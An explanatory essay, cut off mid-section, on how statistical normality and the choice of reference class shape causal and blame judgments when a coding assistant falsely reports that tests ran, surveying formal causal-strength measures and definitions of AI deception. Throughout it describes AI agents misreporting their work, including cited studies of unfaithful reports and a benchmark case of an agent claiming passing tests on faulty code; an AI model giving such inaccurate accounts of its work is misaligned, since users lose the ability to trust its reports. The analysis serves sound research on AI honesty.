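# The reference-class problem for statistical normality of a trained model's behavior

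## What is statistical normality, and why would blame for deception depend on it?

The statistical normality of an act is how frequent it is in some stated body of behavior. On several theories of causation, when two events both contribute to an outcome, the more unusual one is more of a cause. This idea is awkward to apply to a trained AI model, because a false statement by the model may be rare in the text it learned from but common in its everyday use, or rare for that model but common among its competitors. The verdict on who or what caused a deception can therefore depend on which body of behavior someone chooses to count. This is the reference-class problem for a model's behavior, named after an older problem in the philosophy of probability about which group to count a case in.

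### One false belief, two causes

A coding assistant is an AI system that edits software and runs commands for a user. Suppose one finishes a task and reports that it ran the project's tests and they passed, when it ran none. The user doesn't check and believes that the tests ran. Let $C$ be the false report, $A$ the user's failure to check, and $E$ the user's false belief, each equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. $E$ happens only if both $C$ and $A$ do, because an honest report would not have misled the user, and checking the command log would have exposed the false report.

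The case is realistic. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other AI agents, compares the builders' final reports with the record of what they did. In the tasks that required building an agent from scratch, the record contradicted six reports, and in four of those the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. Users also have reason to rely on such reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers who delegate long tasks rarely follow each step, so the report often becomes their main account of what happened.

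Which of the two caused the false belief, the assistant's report or the user's failure to check? Courts often use the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without the act. Here both acts pass. Philosophers and computer scientists make the test precise with a causal model, a set of variables and equations saying how each variable depends on the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes this as currently the most popular way to connect causation with claims about what would have happened otherwise. For the coding assistant one equation is enough:

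$$E = \min(C, A)$$

The structure is conjunctive because the outcome needs both causes. In a disjunctive structure, either cause is enough, and $\max$ replaces $\min$. The equality sign works like an assignment in a programming language. Setting $C$ to 0 makes $E$ 0, but if a colleague removes the false belief by telling the user the truth, the report is not undone.

An actual cause is a particular event that brought about a particular outcome on one occasion. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock work with a definition that Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005. As Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, set it out, it has three conditions:

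1. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
2. There is an alternative situation, the witness, in which the candidate cause is absent and so is the outcome.
3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous. (If dropping a match caused a fire, then "dropping a match and sneezing" did not.)

Most of the difficulty is in the second condition, because the witness may also change other variables, within limits. Suppose that lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest, and both occur. Neither passes the but-for test. But the fire depends on the match if lightning does not strike, and that situation can serve as a witness.

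The false report counts as a cause without this. If we write each situation as $(C, A, E)$, the witness for the false report is $(0,1,0)$, where the assistant tells the truth and the user still does not check. The witness for the failure to check is $(1,0,0)$, where the user checks and the assistant still gives the false report. Both are therefore actual causes, and the equation gives no reason to prefer either.

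### Same equations, different verdicts

In other cases with exactly this structure, people do single out one factor as the cause. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, $F = \min(M, O)$, yet people call the match the cause and the oxygen a background condition. People can thus judge causes differently in two cases with the same pattern of dependence, which Halpern and Hitchcock call the problem of isomorphism.

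One of their illustrations compares the burning forest with a story about a poisoner. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the victim lives. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match, so the equations correspond term by term. It seems reasonable to call both the lightning and the match causes of the fire, but most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. No theory that uses only the equations can fit both judgments.

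Halpern and Hitchcock respond by adding information about what is normal, an approach Halpern had already tried in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). They draw on three related notions. A default is what one assumes without further information. For example, one assumes that Tweety the bird can fly until one learns that Tweety is a penguin. A typical feature is both common in a kind and characteristic of it. Normality, in their formal account, is a property of whole situations, or "worlds". One world is more normal than another if some variables take more typical values in it and none take less typical ones. If each world has a more typical value for some variable, the two are usually incomparable.

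With this ordering, a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The more normal the best witness for a cause, the more willing people should be to call it the cause. A world without oxygen is very abnormal, so oxygen doesn't count as a cause of an ordinary fire. In a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the same equation holds, but the absence of oxygen is normal, so oxygen does count as a cause.

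Now apply this to the coding assistant. Suppose that assistants usually report honestly and users usually do not check. Then, writing $\succ$ for "is more normal than",

$$(0,1,0) \succ (1,1,1) \succ (1,0,0).$$

The witness for the false report is more normal than the actual world, and the witness for the failure to check is less normal, so only the report counts as a cause. If false reports were routine and users usually checked, the order would reverse, and only the user's failure to check would count as a cause. The assistant's action and the equation are the same in both cases, and only the default differs.

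The account also has trouble when false reports and unchecked reports are both routine. The actual world is then more normal than either witness, so neither act counts as a cause. A referee of Halpern and Hitchcock's paper raised the general worry that a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never count as a cause. John Stuart Mill had already made a related complaint, that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis dismissed the habit of singling out one of them as "invidious discrimination". On this view, normality explains which cause people mention, but not which events are causes.

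Halpern and Hitchcock agree that the causal structure described by the equations is objective. They concede that actual causation is not objective in the same way, because its job is to assign responsibility after the fact, which requires being selective. (*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that some authors now argue for pluralism about actual causation.) On their view, then, a lot depends on the choice of default. Halpern and Hitchcock say that one can defend or criticize this choice on rational grounds, as a lawyer would have to, but they deliberately do not say which choice is right.

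Even if we agreed on what caused a harm, we would still have to decide who is to blame. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, treats cause, degree of responsibility and degree of blame as separate notions, and formal measures of causal strength add further ways to turn frequencies into degrees. Jonathan Livengood put a case to Halpern and Hitchcock in which a neighbor agrees to water someone's flowers but doesn't, and the flowers die. Everyone knew the neighbor was unreliable, so the case raises the question of whether people can escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock's hunch, for which they offered no data, was that the neighbor is no less culpable, but that people would see the neighbor as less of a cause and shift some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner who relied on them. A user who relies on an assistant with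 a record of false reports is in a position much like the homeowner's, which suggests that a bad record could lower the assistant's causal share without excusing its false reports.

### Common and still wrong

So far "usual" has meant frequent. An act can also be normal in a second sense, because it conforms to a prescriptive norm, a rule about how an agent ought to behave, whatever agents usually do. Moral rules, laws, office policies and standards for how a machine should work are all prescriptive norms.

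Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser that separates the two senses of normality. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both groups typically do. One morning a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. The structure is again conjunctive. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the administrative assistant. The rule can explain that gap, but frequency cannot easily do so, since both groups typically took pens.

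In everyday talk, people mix the two senses of "normal". Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities. Some estimated the average amount, some gave the ideal and others gave the normal amount. For daily television, the estimated average was four hours and the "normal" amount was about three. For 70% of the quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. Someone who calls an assistant's false report abnormal may therefore mean that it is rare, wrong or some blend of the two, and only the claim about rarity needs a reference class.

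The difference matters in practice for coding assistants. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). If that rate is typical, an unfaithful report is not statistically unusual, but it still misinforms its reader, and there is just as much reason for a rule against it.

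The figure also covers much more than invented test runs. Yang and colleagues separately sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, and only 13 (3.8%) misreported whether or when the agent took an action, or what that action changed. Because the sample contains only admitted failures, the 3.8% is not a rate for reports in general. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment with four coding agents. The commands of two of them, Claude Code and Codex CLI, could be read automatically, and in all 288 of their steps these agents ran the tests before sending a closing report. Reporting a test run without running any tests would have been unprecedented there. The two studies don't conflict, since they count different things on different tasks, but someone could cite either one as evidence of what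 coding agents normally do.

### What makes the report a deception

A false report can be an honest mistake. For the coding assistant's report to be a deception, more has to be true, and one widely cited account of what comes from Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the idea informally: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Their formal version says that an agent $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if

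1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision,
2. $T$ has a false belief about $\phi$, and
3. $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

Clause 1 contains the causal requirement. Strictly, it concerns the target's decision, while the informal version concerns causing a belief. The two are closer than they look because the definition identifies beliefs by behavior. Let $\phi$ be "the tests ran", and let the user's decision be whether to merge the new code into the project. The user believes $\phi$ if they act as they would after watching the tests run, and would act differently after seeing that the tests had not run. A user who would merge the code either way has no identifiable belief about the tests, and so does not satisfy clause 2.

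Clause 3 applies the same standard to the assistant. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adapts the definition to algorithms and excludes hallucinations, bugs and any output that the system itself acts on as if it were true. An assistant that lost track of its own commands and carried on as though the tests had passed would be mistaken, not deceptive. Yang and colleagues' figure of 37.24% does not separate such cases from the rest, but some benchmarks try to. In an example from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent left faulty code unchanged, then reported that all tests were passing and the system was ready for release. The assessment classifies this as deception and explicitly rules out ordinary error.

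That leaves intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed. To test this, one could tell the assistant that the user will merge the code regardless of the report. If it then reports honestly, getting the merge was part of its reason for the false report. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of this kind on the language model GPT-4. Asked about taking aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 urged the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By this criterion, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance on its way.

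The same paper ties deception to actual causation by proving that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. The proof relies on there being another decision under which the outcome would not have happened, and it doesn't use normality. So on this definition, a false report that an assistant makes on every job can be just as deceptive as one it makes once, though a default can change how causal responsibility is divided between the report and the user's failure to check. If "causes" in clause 1 were read in Halpern and Hitchcock's sense and false reports were the default, the report would no longer be an actual cause of the merge. The assistant would then, oddly, escape the charge of deception because it lies so often.

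A definition of deception that leaves out intention still has to address causation. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) sets intention aside, but its test is whether a system's signals lead the receiver to form false beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system.

### Frequent or rare compared with what?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of developing a trained model. Developers first collect and filter a very large body of data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model. Developers then adapt the base model through fine-tuning. They may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. They connect the model to other software, such as tools for running commands, and deploy the resulting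 system to users. After release, they gather feedback and often fine-tune the model again, so the stages overlap in practice.

Each stage has its own record of behavior in which someone could count false reports about tests. The pretraining text largely records what people wrote. The fine-tuning data contains the examples and rewarded attempts that shaped this particular model, and deployment logs record what it then did for users. Other companies' models, given similar tasks, provide another set of cases. Anyone who calls the assistant's false report statistically abnormal, and so more of a cause than the user's failure to check, must first specify what behavior they are comparing it with.

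## How does a frequency become a degree of causal responsibility?

Suppose someone has chosen a reference class and counted how often the false report occurs in it. Let $p$ be the probability of the false report in that class, so $p = 0.1$ means one job in ten ends with a false report like this one. Let $a$ be the probability that a user does not check, counted in some body of user behavior. On this occasion the assistant gave the false report ($C = 1$), the user did not check ($A = 1$), and the false belief followed ($E = 1$). To what degree was each of the first two events a cause of the third?

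Several formal measures take $p$ and $a$ as inputs and give an answer. When the false belief needs both causes, the measures that use probabilities agree about which cause is greater, although their scores differ a lot. When either of two causes would have been enough, they disagree about whether a rare falsehood is more of a cause or less. (The calculations assume that $C$ and $A$ are independent. This is a simplification, since a user who has caught an assistant in one false report will probably check the next one.)

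### A cutoff at one half

Halpern and Hitchcock rank worlds by normality without using numbers, so a frequency must be translated before their account can use it. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2015) makes the obvious translation, counting an event as typical if its probability is above one half.

The witness for the report, $(0,1,0)$, differs from the actual world, $(1,1,1)$, in the report and the belief. The belief follows its equation in both worlds, so the comparison depends only on whether an honest or a false report is more typical. The witness is at least as normal as the actual world exactly when $p \le 1/2$. When $p > 1/2$, the report is not a cause. By the same reasoning, the user's failure to check counts as a cause exactly when $a \le 1/2$.

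This discards most of the information in the measured frequency. False-report rates of 51% and 99% lead to the same verdict, while a move from 49% to 51% changes the report from a cause to a non-cause. Beckers and Vennekens call it "quite radical" that a typical event can never be a cause.

The ranking is also not very informative when both acts are rare. If $p = 0.01$ and $a = 0.4$, both acts count as causes, but each witness has one typical and one atypical value, so the two witnesses are incomparable and neither cause ranks above the other. Halpern and Hitchcock allow an extra judgment to rank them, for example that false reports are more unusual than unchecked ones, but someone has to add that judgment by hand.

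The ranking does better with long causal chains. In Halpern and Hitchcock's telling of *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case from 1877, a lit match on a ship ignited a cask of rum, the ship burned, the insurer Lloyd's lost a large sum, and a ruined executive killed himself. The court ruled that lighting the match did not cause the death. In their model, the death depends on the match only if several unusual conditions hold: rum near the match, more flammable material near the rum, insurance with Lloyd's, and an unstable executive. A witness for the match has to keep all of these conditions, while a witness for the financial loss has to keep only the executive's instability. The witness for the loss is therefore more normal, which makes the loss a better cause of the death. Similarly, if a false report about tests led to a merge and then, through a series of unlikely failures, to a hospital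 losing its records, the report would be a weaker cause of the lost records than the later links in the chain, however small $p$ was.

Frequency is also only one possible basis for the ranking. Not checking is an omission, and philosophers disagree about whether omissions cause anything. Halpern and Hitchcock represent this as a disagreement about normality. Someone who regards not acting as always more typical than acting will never count the user's failure to check as a cause, even if 99% of users check. Someone who thinks an omission is a cause only when the person was supposed to act will count it only if checking was the user's job. Only people who take "typical" to mean "frequent" can settle the question by counting how many users check.

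### Probabilities in place of ranks

Beckers and Vennekens keep the idea that normality matters but drop the cutoff. They write a situation as a list of causal laws with probabilities attached. The coding case needs three: the report is false with probability $p$, the user does not check with probability $a$, and the false belief arises if both happen. Their final definition multiplies two numbers:

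$$\text{strength}(C) = P(\text{no } E \text{ if we remove } C) \times P(\text{not } C)$$

To compute the first factor, we hold the user's failure to check fixed and replace the false report with an honest one. The false belief then cannot arise, so this factor is 1. The second factor is the probability of an honest report, $1-p$, so the false report's strength is also $1-p$. The same steps give $1-a$ for the user's failure to check. An unusual alternative now lowers the score instead of being excluded.

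They support the change with two dice games. In the first, a contestant throws a ten-sided die and wins a car on a 1. After any other result there are 100 further throws, and the contestant still wins if none of them is a 1. The first throw is a 1. That throw surely caused the win, but it can't be counted as a cause under the ranking. The contestant has to lose in any witness, so some later throw has to be a 1. That is itself unusual, and no such world is at least as normal as what happened. On the probabilistic version, the first throw has a strength of about 0.9, because the chance of missing is 0.9 and a contestant who misses is almost certain to lose.

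The example is also a reason not to grade a cause by its best witness alone. The most likely way to lose, throwing a 1 on the second throw, has a probability of only 0.09. Beckers and Vennekens argue that all the ways of losing should count together.

In the second game, any first throw below 7 wins. Such a throw has a probability of 0.6, so it is typical, and under the ranking it again does not count as a cause of the win, but the formula gives it a causal strength of 0.4. This case matters more for a trained model because it shows that a common act can still have a substantial share of the causal responsibility for its outcome.

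Beckers and Vennekens also separate the two senses of "normal" that Halpern and Hitchcock combine into one ranking. They allow a law to carry a second probability for how things ought to go, which replaces the statistical probability. In the story of the receptionist's pens, they stipulate that the professor takes a pen with probability 0.7 and the administrative assistant with probability 0.8. Using only these frequencies, their final formula gives the professor a causal strength of 0.3 and the assistant 0.2. When the rule against professors taking pens replaces the professor's 0.7 with a probability near zero, the professor's strength rises to nearly 1 and the assistant's stays at 0.2.

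The same substitution would work for the coding assistant. A strict rule against reporting tests that never ran would set the probability of the false report to 0 and its strength to 1, whatever its frequency. The reference class would then not affect the report's score. It matters only to someone who wants a purely statistical verdict or has no rule to apply.

### Weighing necessity against sufficiency

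Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, proposed a measure of causal strength based on the hypothesis that people judge whether one event caused another by imagining alternatives, and that they imagine normal ones more often. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) developed and tested the measure in *Normality and actual causal strength*. They say it rests on an intuition about psychology, not about what causal strength really is.

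For the false report, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Imagine a false report with probability $p$ and an honest one with probability $1-p$.
2. If the imagined report is honest, test whether the false report was necessary. Hold the user's failure to check fixed and see whether the false belief goes away. It always does, so this test scores 1.
3. If the imagined report is false, test whether it is sufficient. Let the user's behavior vary and see whether the false belief arises. It does when the user fails to check, so this test scores $a$ on average.

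The two tests handle the user differently on purpose. Icard and colleagues follow earlier work suggesting that people are content if a cause was necessary in the actual circumstances, but want it to be sufficient across somewhat different ones. Averaging over many imagined cases gives the strength of the report, usually written $\kappa$:

$$\kappa(C) = (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot a = 1 - p(1-a)$$

Exchanging the roles of the report and the user gives

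$$\kappa(A) = (1-a)\cdot 1 + a\cdot p = 1 - a(1-p)$$

and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\kappa(C) - \kappa(A) = a - p.$$

So the report is the greater cause exactly when $p < a$, meaning that false reports are rarer than unchecked ones. Beckers and Vennekens's scores of $1-p$ and $1-a$ also differ by $a-p$, because each $\kappa$ score is their score plus $pa$, the normal probability of the false belief.

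The table compares the verdicts for some made-up values. In each pair of scores, the report comes first and the user second.

| $p$ | $a$ | Witness rule | $1-p$ and $1-a$ | $\kappa(C)$ and $\kappa(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | report only | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | both, unranked | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.86, 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | neither | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.88, 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | user only | 0.20, 0.90 | 0.28, 0.98 |

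The agreement on $a-p$ goes further than these two measures. Icard and colleagues review several older ones, including $\Delta P$, which is the probability of the effect with the cause minus its probability without the cause. For the report this is simply $a$, so the frequency of false reports does not affect the report's own score. Some psychologists think this is as it should be, because how often a cause occurs is a separate matter from how strongly it acts. But the user's $\Delta P$ is $p$, so the gap between the two is $a-p$ once again. Someone who keeps the reference class out of the assistant's score will find it in the user's score instead. (Many of the older measures were meant for general claims, such as how strongly smoking causes cancer, and not for single events.)

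The measures differ on whose responsibility changes when the assistant has a bad record. Suppose 95% of users do not check, and let $p$ rise from 0 to 1. On Beckers and Vennekens's measure, the report's strength falls from 1 to 0 and the user's stays at 0.05. On $\kappa$, the report's strength falls only from 1 to 0.95, while the user's rises from 0.05 to 1. So when users rarely check, no choice of reference class for the assistant can lower the report's $\kappa$ by much. The shift under $\kappa$ is closer to what Halpern and Hitchcock expected in the case of the unreliable neighbor and the dead flowers, where part of the responsibility moves to the homeowner who relied on the neighbor.

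The size of the scores would matter if someone divided responsibility in proportion to them, which none of these papers proposes. With $p = 0.6$ and $a = 0.8$, the report would receive two thirds of the total on Beckers and Vennekens's measure and about 56% on $\kappa$. Changing the formula can therefore change the assistant's share even when everyone agrees on the reference class.

### When either falsehood would have been enough

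Now suppose that a second AI system reviews the code and also states, falsely, that the tests ran. The user reads both statements, checks neither, and would have believed either one alone. Let $B$ be the second false statement and $b$ its normal probability. The structure is now disjunctive:

$$E = \max(C, B)$$

To find $\kappa$ for the assistant's report, run the same two tests. If the imagined report is honest, the reviewer's false statement is still there and the user is still misled, so the report was not necessary and the first test scores 0. If the imagined report is false, the user is misled whatever the reviewer does, so the second test scores 1. Hence

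$$\kappa(C) = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p\cdot 1 = p,$$

and the reviewer's strength is $b$. Rarity now lowers responsibility, and the more habitual source of falsehoods is the greater cause. Icard and Knobe drew this prediction from the measure, and Icard and colleagues describe experiments in which people's ratings bore it out.

A familiar defense from developers is that their model almost never makes false reports. That rarity makes a false report more of a cause if the user could have caught the falsehood by checking, but less of one if another system made the same false report. So we need to know the causal structure to tell which reference class favors the developer.

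The result is hard to accept as an account of what anyone deserves. Two systems might each make a false statement about tests once in a hundred jobs and happen to do so on the same job. Each would get a causal strength of 0.01, even though either statement alone was enough to mislead the user and no honest party contributed anything. The result may still be right as a description of how people talk about causes, which is all that Icard and colleagues set out to give.

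The other two approaches don't share this result. On Halpern and Hitchcock's rule, the only possible witness for either false statement is $(0,0,0)$, the world where both sources are honest. Because the two statements share a witness, they always tie, and either both are causes or neither is. (Halpern and Hitchcock note the same about the bodyguard's antidote and the assassin's change of heart.) If false statements are rare for both sources, both count as causes. If they are rare for the assistant but routine for the reviewer, the witness is incomparable with the actual world and neither counts, which is strange, given that the user has just received two false statements.

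On Beckers and Vennekens's definition, the reviewer's statement does not stay fixed when we remove the assistant's, because the assistant's report could have misled the user without it. The false belief then fails to arise with probability $1-b$, and the report's strength is

$$(1-b)(1-p).$$

The reviewer's strength is the same, so the two sources tie again, but here rarity raises both scores. With $p = 0.01$ and $b = 0.3$, each source has a strength of about 0.69, whereas $\kappa$ is 0.01 for the assistant and 0.3 for the reviewer. There is no shared gap like $a-p$ to use instead.

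### Correlation across imagined alternatives

Quillien and Lucas (2023) propose a different calculation in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*. In their model, people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and call $C$ a cause of $E$ to the extent that the two are correlated across those alternatives. Quillien and Lucas suggest that this helps people find causes that generalize, meaning they would have led to the outcome even if the details had been different.

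The imagined alternatives stay close to what actually happened. For each basic event, the model copies the actual outcome with probability $s$ and otherwise draws from the normal probabilities. Since the false report did occur, it appears in the alternatives with probability

$$p' = s + (1-s)p.$$

The value of $s$ that best fitted their experiments was 0.73. If $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, then $p'$ rises only from about 0.76 to 0.97, so a large disagreement about the reference class becomes a smaller one about what to imagine. Defining $a'$ in the same way, the report's strength in the conjunctive case works out as

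$$\sqrt{\frac{a'(1-p')}{1-p'a'}}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $a = 0.8$, this is about 0.90 for the report and 0.38 for the user. The report is again the greater cause exactly when $p < a$. In the disjunctive case, the source that is false more often is the greater cause, as with $\kappa$, but a source's strength now also depends on how often the other source is false.

The two models make different predictions in more complex structures. Suppose a user consults four sources and believes a claim if at least three support it, and all four do. No single source was necessary, so $\kappa$ assigns more responsibility to the sources that support such claims most often. Quillien and Lucas built a game of chance with this structure in which two of the four events were rare and two were common. The rare events correlated more strongly with winning, so their model assigned them more responsibility, as did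 their participants. It is still unclear which model is best, because *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) introduces another, the Exogenous Sampler, which did as well as the leading ones. So for a false report among many sources, whether higher frequency raises or lowers responsibility depends on which model one accepts.

### Which part of a deception the measures grade

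In Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, the measures of causal responsibility apply only to the word "causes" in the first condition, which is that the assistant intentionally causes the user's decision. Whether the tests ran, and whether this assistant believed they had, do not depend on how often assistants lie about tests.

An honest mistake and a deception with the same $p$ and $a$ get the same score on every measure, so causal strength does not measure how deceptive a behavior is.

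The definition also requires a yes-or-no answer, but the measures give a number, so anyone who combines them has to set a threshold for how much strength is enough. If any positive amount is enough, the choice of measure still matters a little. The witness rule can remove the causal condition once false reports are more common than honest ones. Beckers and Vennekens's score reaches zero only at $p = 1$, when every report in the reference class is false and no rule replaces the frequency. Icard and Knobe note that $\kappa$ never reaches zero when both the cause and the outcome occurred. On either of the probabilistic measures, frequency could excuse an assistant only if the threshold were fairly high, and nobody has argued for a particular threshold.

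### Choosing alternatives is not choosing frequencies

The word "intentionally" requires a separate choice, which is easy to confuse with the choice of reference class. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses much the same test of intention as Ward and colleagues: whether another act would be just as good if the outcome were guaranteed. But it compares the act only with a reference set, which contains some or all of the other acts the agent could have chosen. If guaranteeing a single outcome doesn't make any of those acts as good, one looks for the smallest group of outcomes whose guarantee would.

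Suppose the coding assistant's choices maximize a score. It gets 5 points if the user merges the code and 3 for saving the time testing takes. Suppose also that the tests would have passed.

| Act | User merges | Time saved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the false report | yes | yes | 8 |
| Run the tests and report them | yes | no | 5 |
| Admit that no tests ran | no | yes | 3 |

If the reference set contains only the admission, admitting the truth scores 8 once the merge is guaranteed, as much as the false report. The assistant therefore intended to affect the merge, which is the intention that deception requires. If the set contains only running the tests, guaranteeing the merge changes nothing, because the user would have merged anyway. Guaranteeing the saved time raises the score of running the tests to 8, so the assistant intended only to save time and did not intentionally cause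 the user's decision. If the set contains both alternatives, the assistant intended to affect both the merge and the time saved.

Including every alternative in the reference set can give a result that seems wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist choosing between a program that supports five schools and four clinics and one that supports two schools and five clinics. He values schools and clinics equally and picks the first. If the reference set includes the second program, the definition implies that he intended to support only the schools, because with five schools guaranteed he would switch to the program with more clinics. If the set contains only doing nothing, the definition implies that he intended to support both, which seems right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow the set to include whatever society regards as the moral choice. For the coding assistant,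 that would be a reason to include the honest admission even if no assistant ever makes one.

An alternative in the reference set counts in full, however rarely anyone chooses it. A reference class, by contrast, is used to measure how often agents perform an act and doesn't specify what a particular agent could have done instead. Two people could agree that $p = 0.1$ and still disagree about whether the assistant intended the merge, because one compares the report with an admission and the other compares it with running the tests.

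Frequency can still matter indirectly, through the choice of reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a natural reference set is often the default act, which may be doing nothing or doing what everyone expects. Under this suggestion, we would conclude that the assistant meant only to save time if assistants usually run the tests, but that it meant to get the merge if they usually admit to skipping them. If false reports are the default, the suggestion fails because an act cannot belong to its own reference set, and someone has to choose another alternative on other grounds.

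Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness does not depend on $p$ either. It starts from how much more likely the act made the bad outcome than an alternative would have. For the false report compared with an honest one, this difference is the probability that the user would not check. Blame is reduced if the alternative would have required a sacrifice, so an assistant that could have told the truth without one gets no reduction. The relevant probability need not be the agent's own estimate. For example, they judge a doctor who prescribes a harmful drug after failing to read the warnings by the probabilities that reading them would have supplied. By that standard, an assistant's blame for misleading a user depends on what it should have expected of the user, and a long record of similar false reports does not reduce it.

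## Why does a trained model have no single reference class?

The false-report rate $p$ is a rate within some class of cases, and any one report belongs to many classes. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* introduces the difficulty with a dog named Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, it seems reasonable to put the probability that Flint has fleas at 0.05. But Flint is also a dachshund, a small dog and a brown dog, and fleas may be more or less common in each of those groups, so the probability can depend on which group is used.

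### One report, three rates

An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be for the coding assistant. Suppose a company has records of 1,000,000 turns, each consisting of one user message and the assistant's reply. The assistant falsely reports a test run in 100 of them. All 100 are among the 5,000 turns that involve coding, and 80 are among the 100 turns in which tests had failed and the user pressed for a quick finish. The report that misled our user is one of those 80.

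| Reference class | Turns | False reports | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All turns | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Coding turns | 5,000 | 100 | 1 in 50 |
| Coding turns with failed tests and a hurried user | 100 | 80 | 4 in 5 |

All three rates are correct, and the highest is 8,000 times the lowest. The company and the user can therefore both be right when the company says that its assistant almost never does this and the user replies that it usually does in situations like this one.

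The lowest rate is low mainly because most of the turns have nothing to do with tests. If another million users asked for recipes, the rate would halve to 1 in 20,000, even if the assistant behaved exactly as before on coding jobs. That seems a good reason to reject the widest class for this act, but it doesn't help us choose between the other two.

The choice of reference class can change which event counts as the greater cause of the user's false belief. If $p < a$, where $a$ is the rate at which users fail to check, the probabilistic measures make the report a greater cause than the user's failure to check. With $a = 0.3$, the report is the greater cause when $p$ is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50, but the failure to check is the greater cause when $p$ is 4 in 5. However, $a$ needs a reference class too. Hurried users probably check less, and if 90% of them don't check, then $a = 0.9$ and the report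 is the greater cause even when $p = 0.8$. Someone who narrows the class for the assistant but not for the user can therefore get a different answer from someone who narrows both.

### Can we avoid the problem by not counting?

Frequentists hold that a probability is a relative frequency, so they need a class to count in. A language model seems to avoid this need because, at each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) without anyone having to count.

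Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other accounts of probability face the same problem. The classical account defines probability as the share of equally possible outcomes that are favorable, which depends on how one divides up the outcomes. The logical account defines it as how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, which varies with the evidence. The propensity account defines it as the tendency of a kind of setup to produce a result, which depends on how much detail one includes in describing the setup. Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and those who require these beliefs to match known frequencies must say which frequencies. Subjectivists who impose no such requirement avoid the problem, but in Hájek's view they leave unclear why probability should guide decisions.

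*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) defends a similar conclusion. It argues that switching from propensities to degrees of belief doesn't help, because the hard part is working out which objective facts should constrain those beliefs.

Hájek's response is to treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually define the probability of a false report $F$ in a situation $h$ by a ratio:

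$$P(F \mid h) = \frac{P(F \text{ and } h)}{P(h)}$$

This requires a probability for $h$ itself, and the ratio is undefined if that probability is zero. Yet a fair coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads if tossed, even when nobody can say how likely the toss is. If conditional probability is the basic notion, "the probability that Flint has fleas" is an incomplete expression, like "the speed of the passenger" on a moving train. The probability that Flint has fleas given that he is a dog can differ from the probability given that he is a dachshund without contradiction.

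Hájek thinks this dissolves what he calls the metaphysical reference-class problem. He concedes that an epistemological problem remains, because anyone making a decision still needs to know which conditional probability to rely on.

Language models fit Hájek's picture well. A model gives probabilities conditional on a prompt, which is all the text it receives, even for a prompt that no user will ever send. Those probabilities do not include how often users will send the prompt. But the causal measures require a single number for $p$, so someone has to decide which prompts to include and how much weight to give each.

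### Whose behavior, and in which situations

We can write that decision as a weighted average:

$$p = \sum_h D(h)\,P_M(F \mid h)$$

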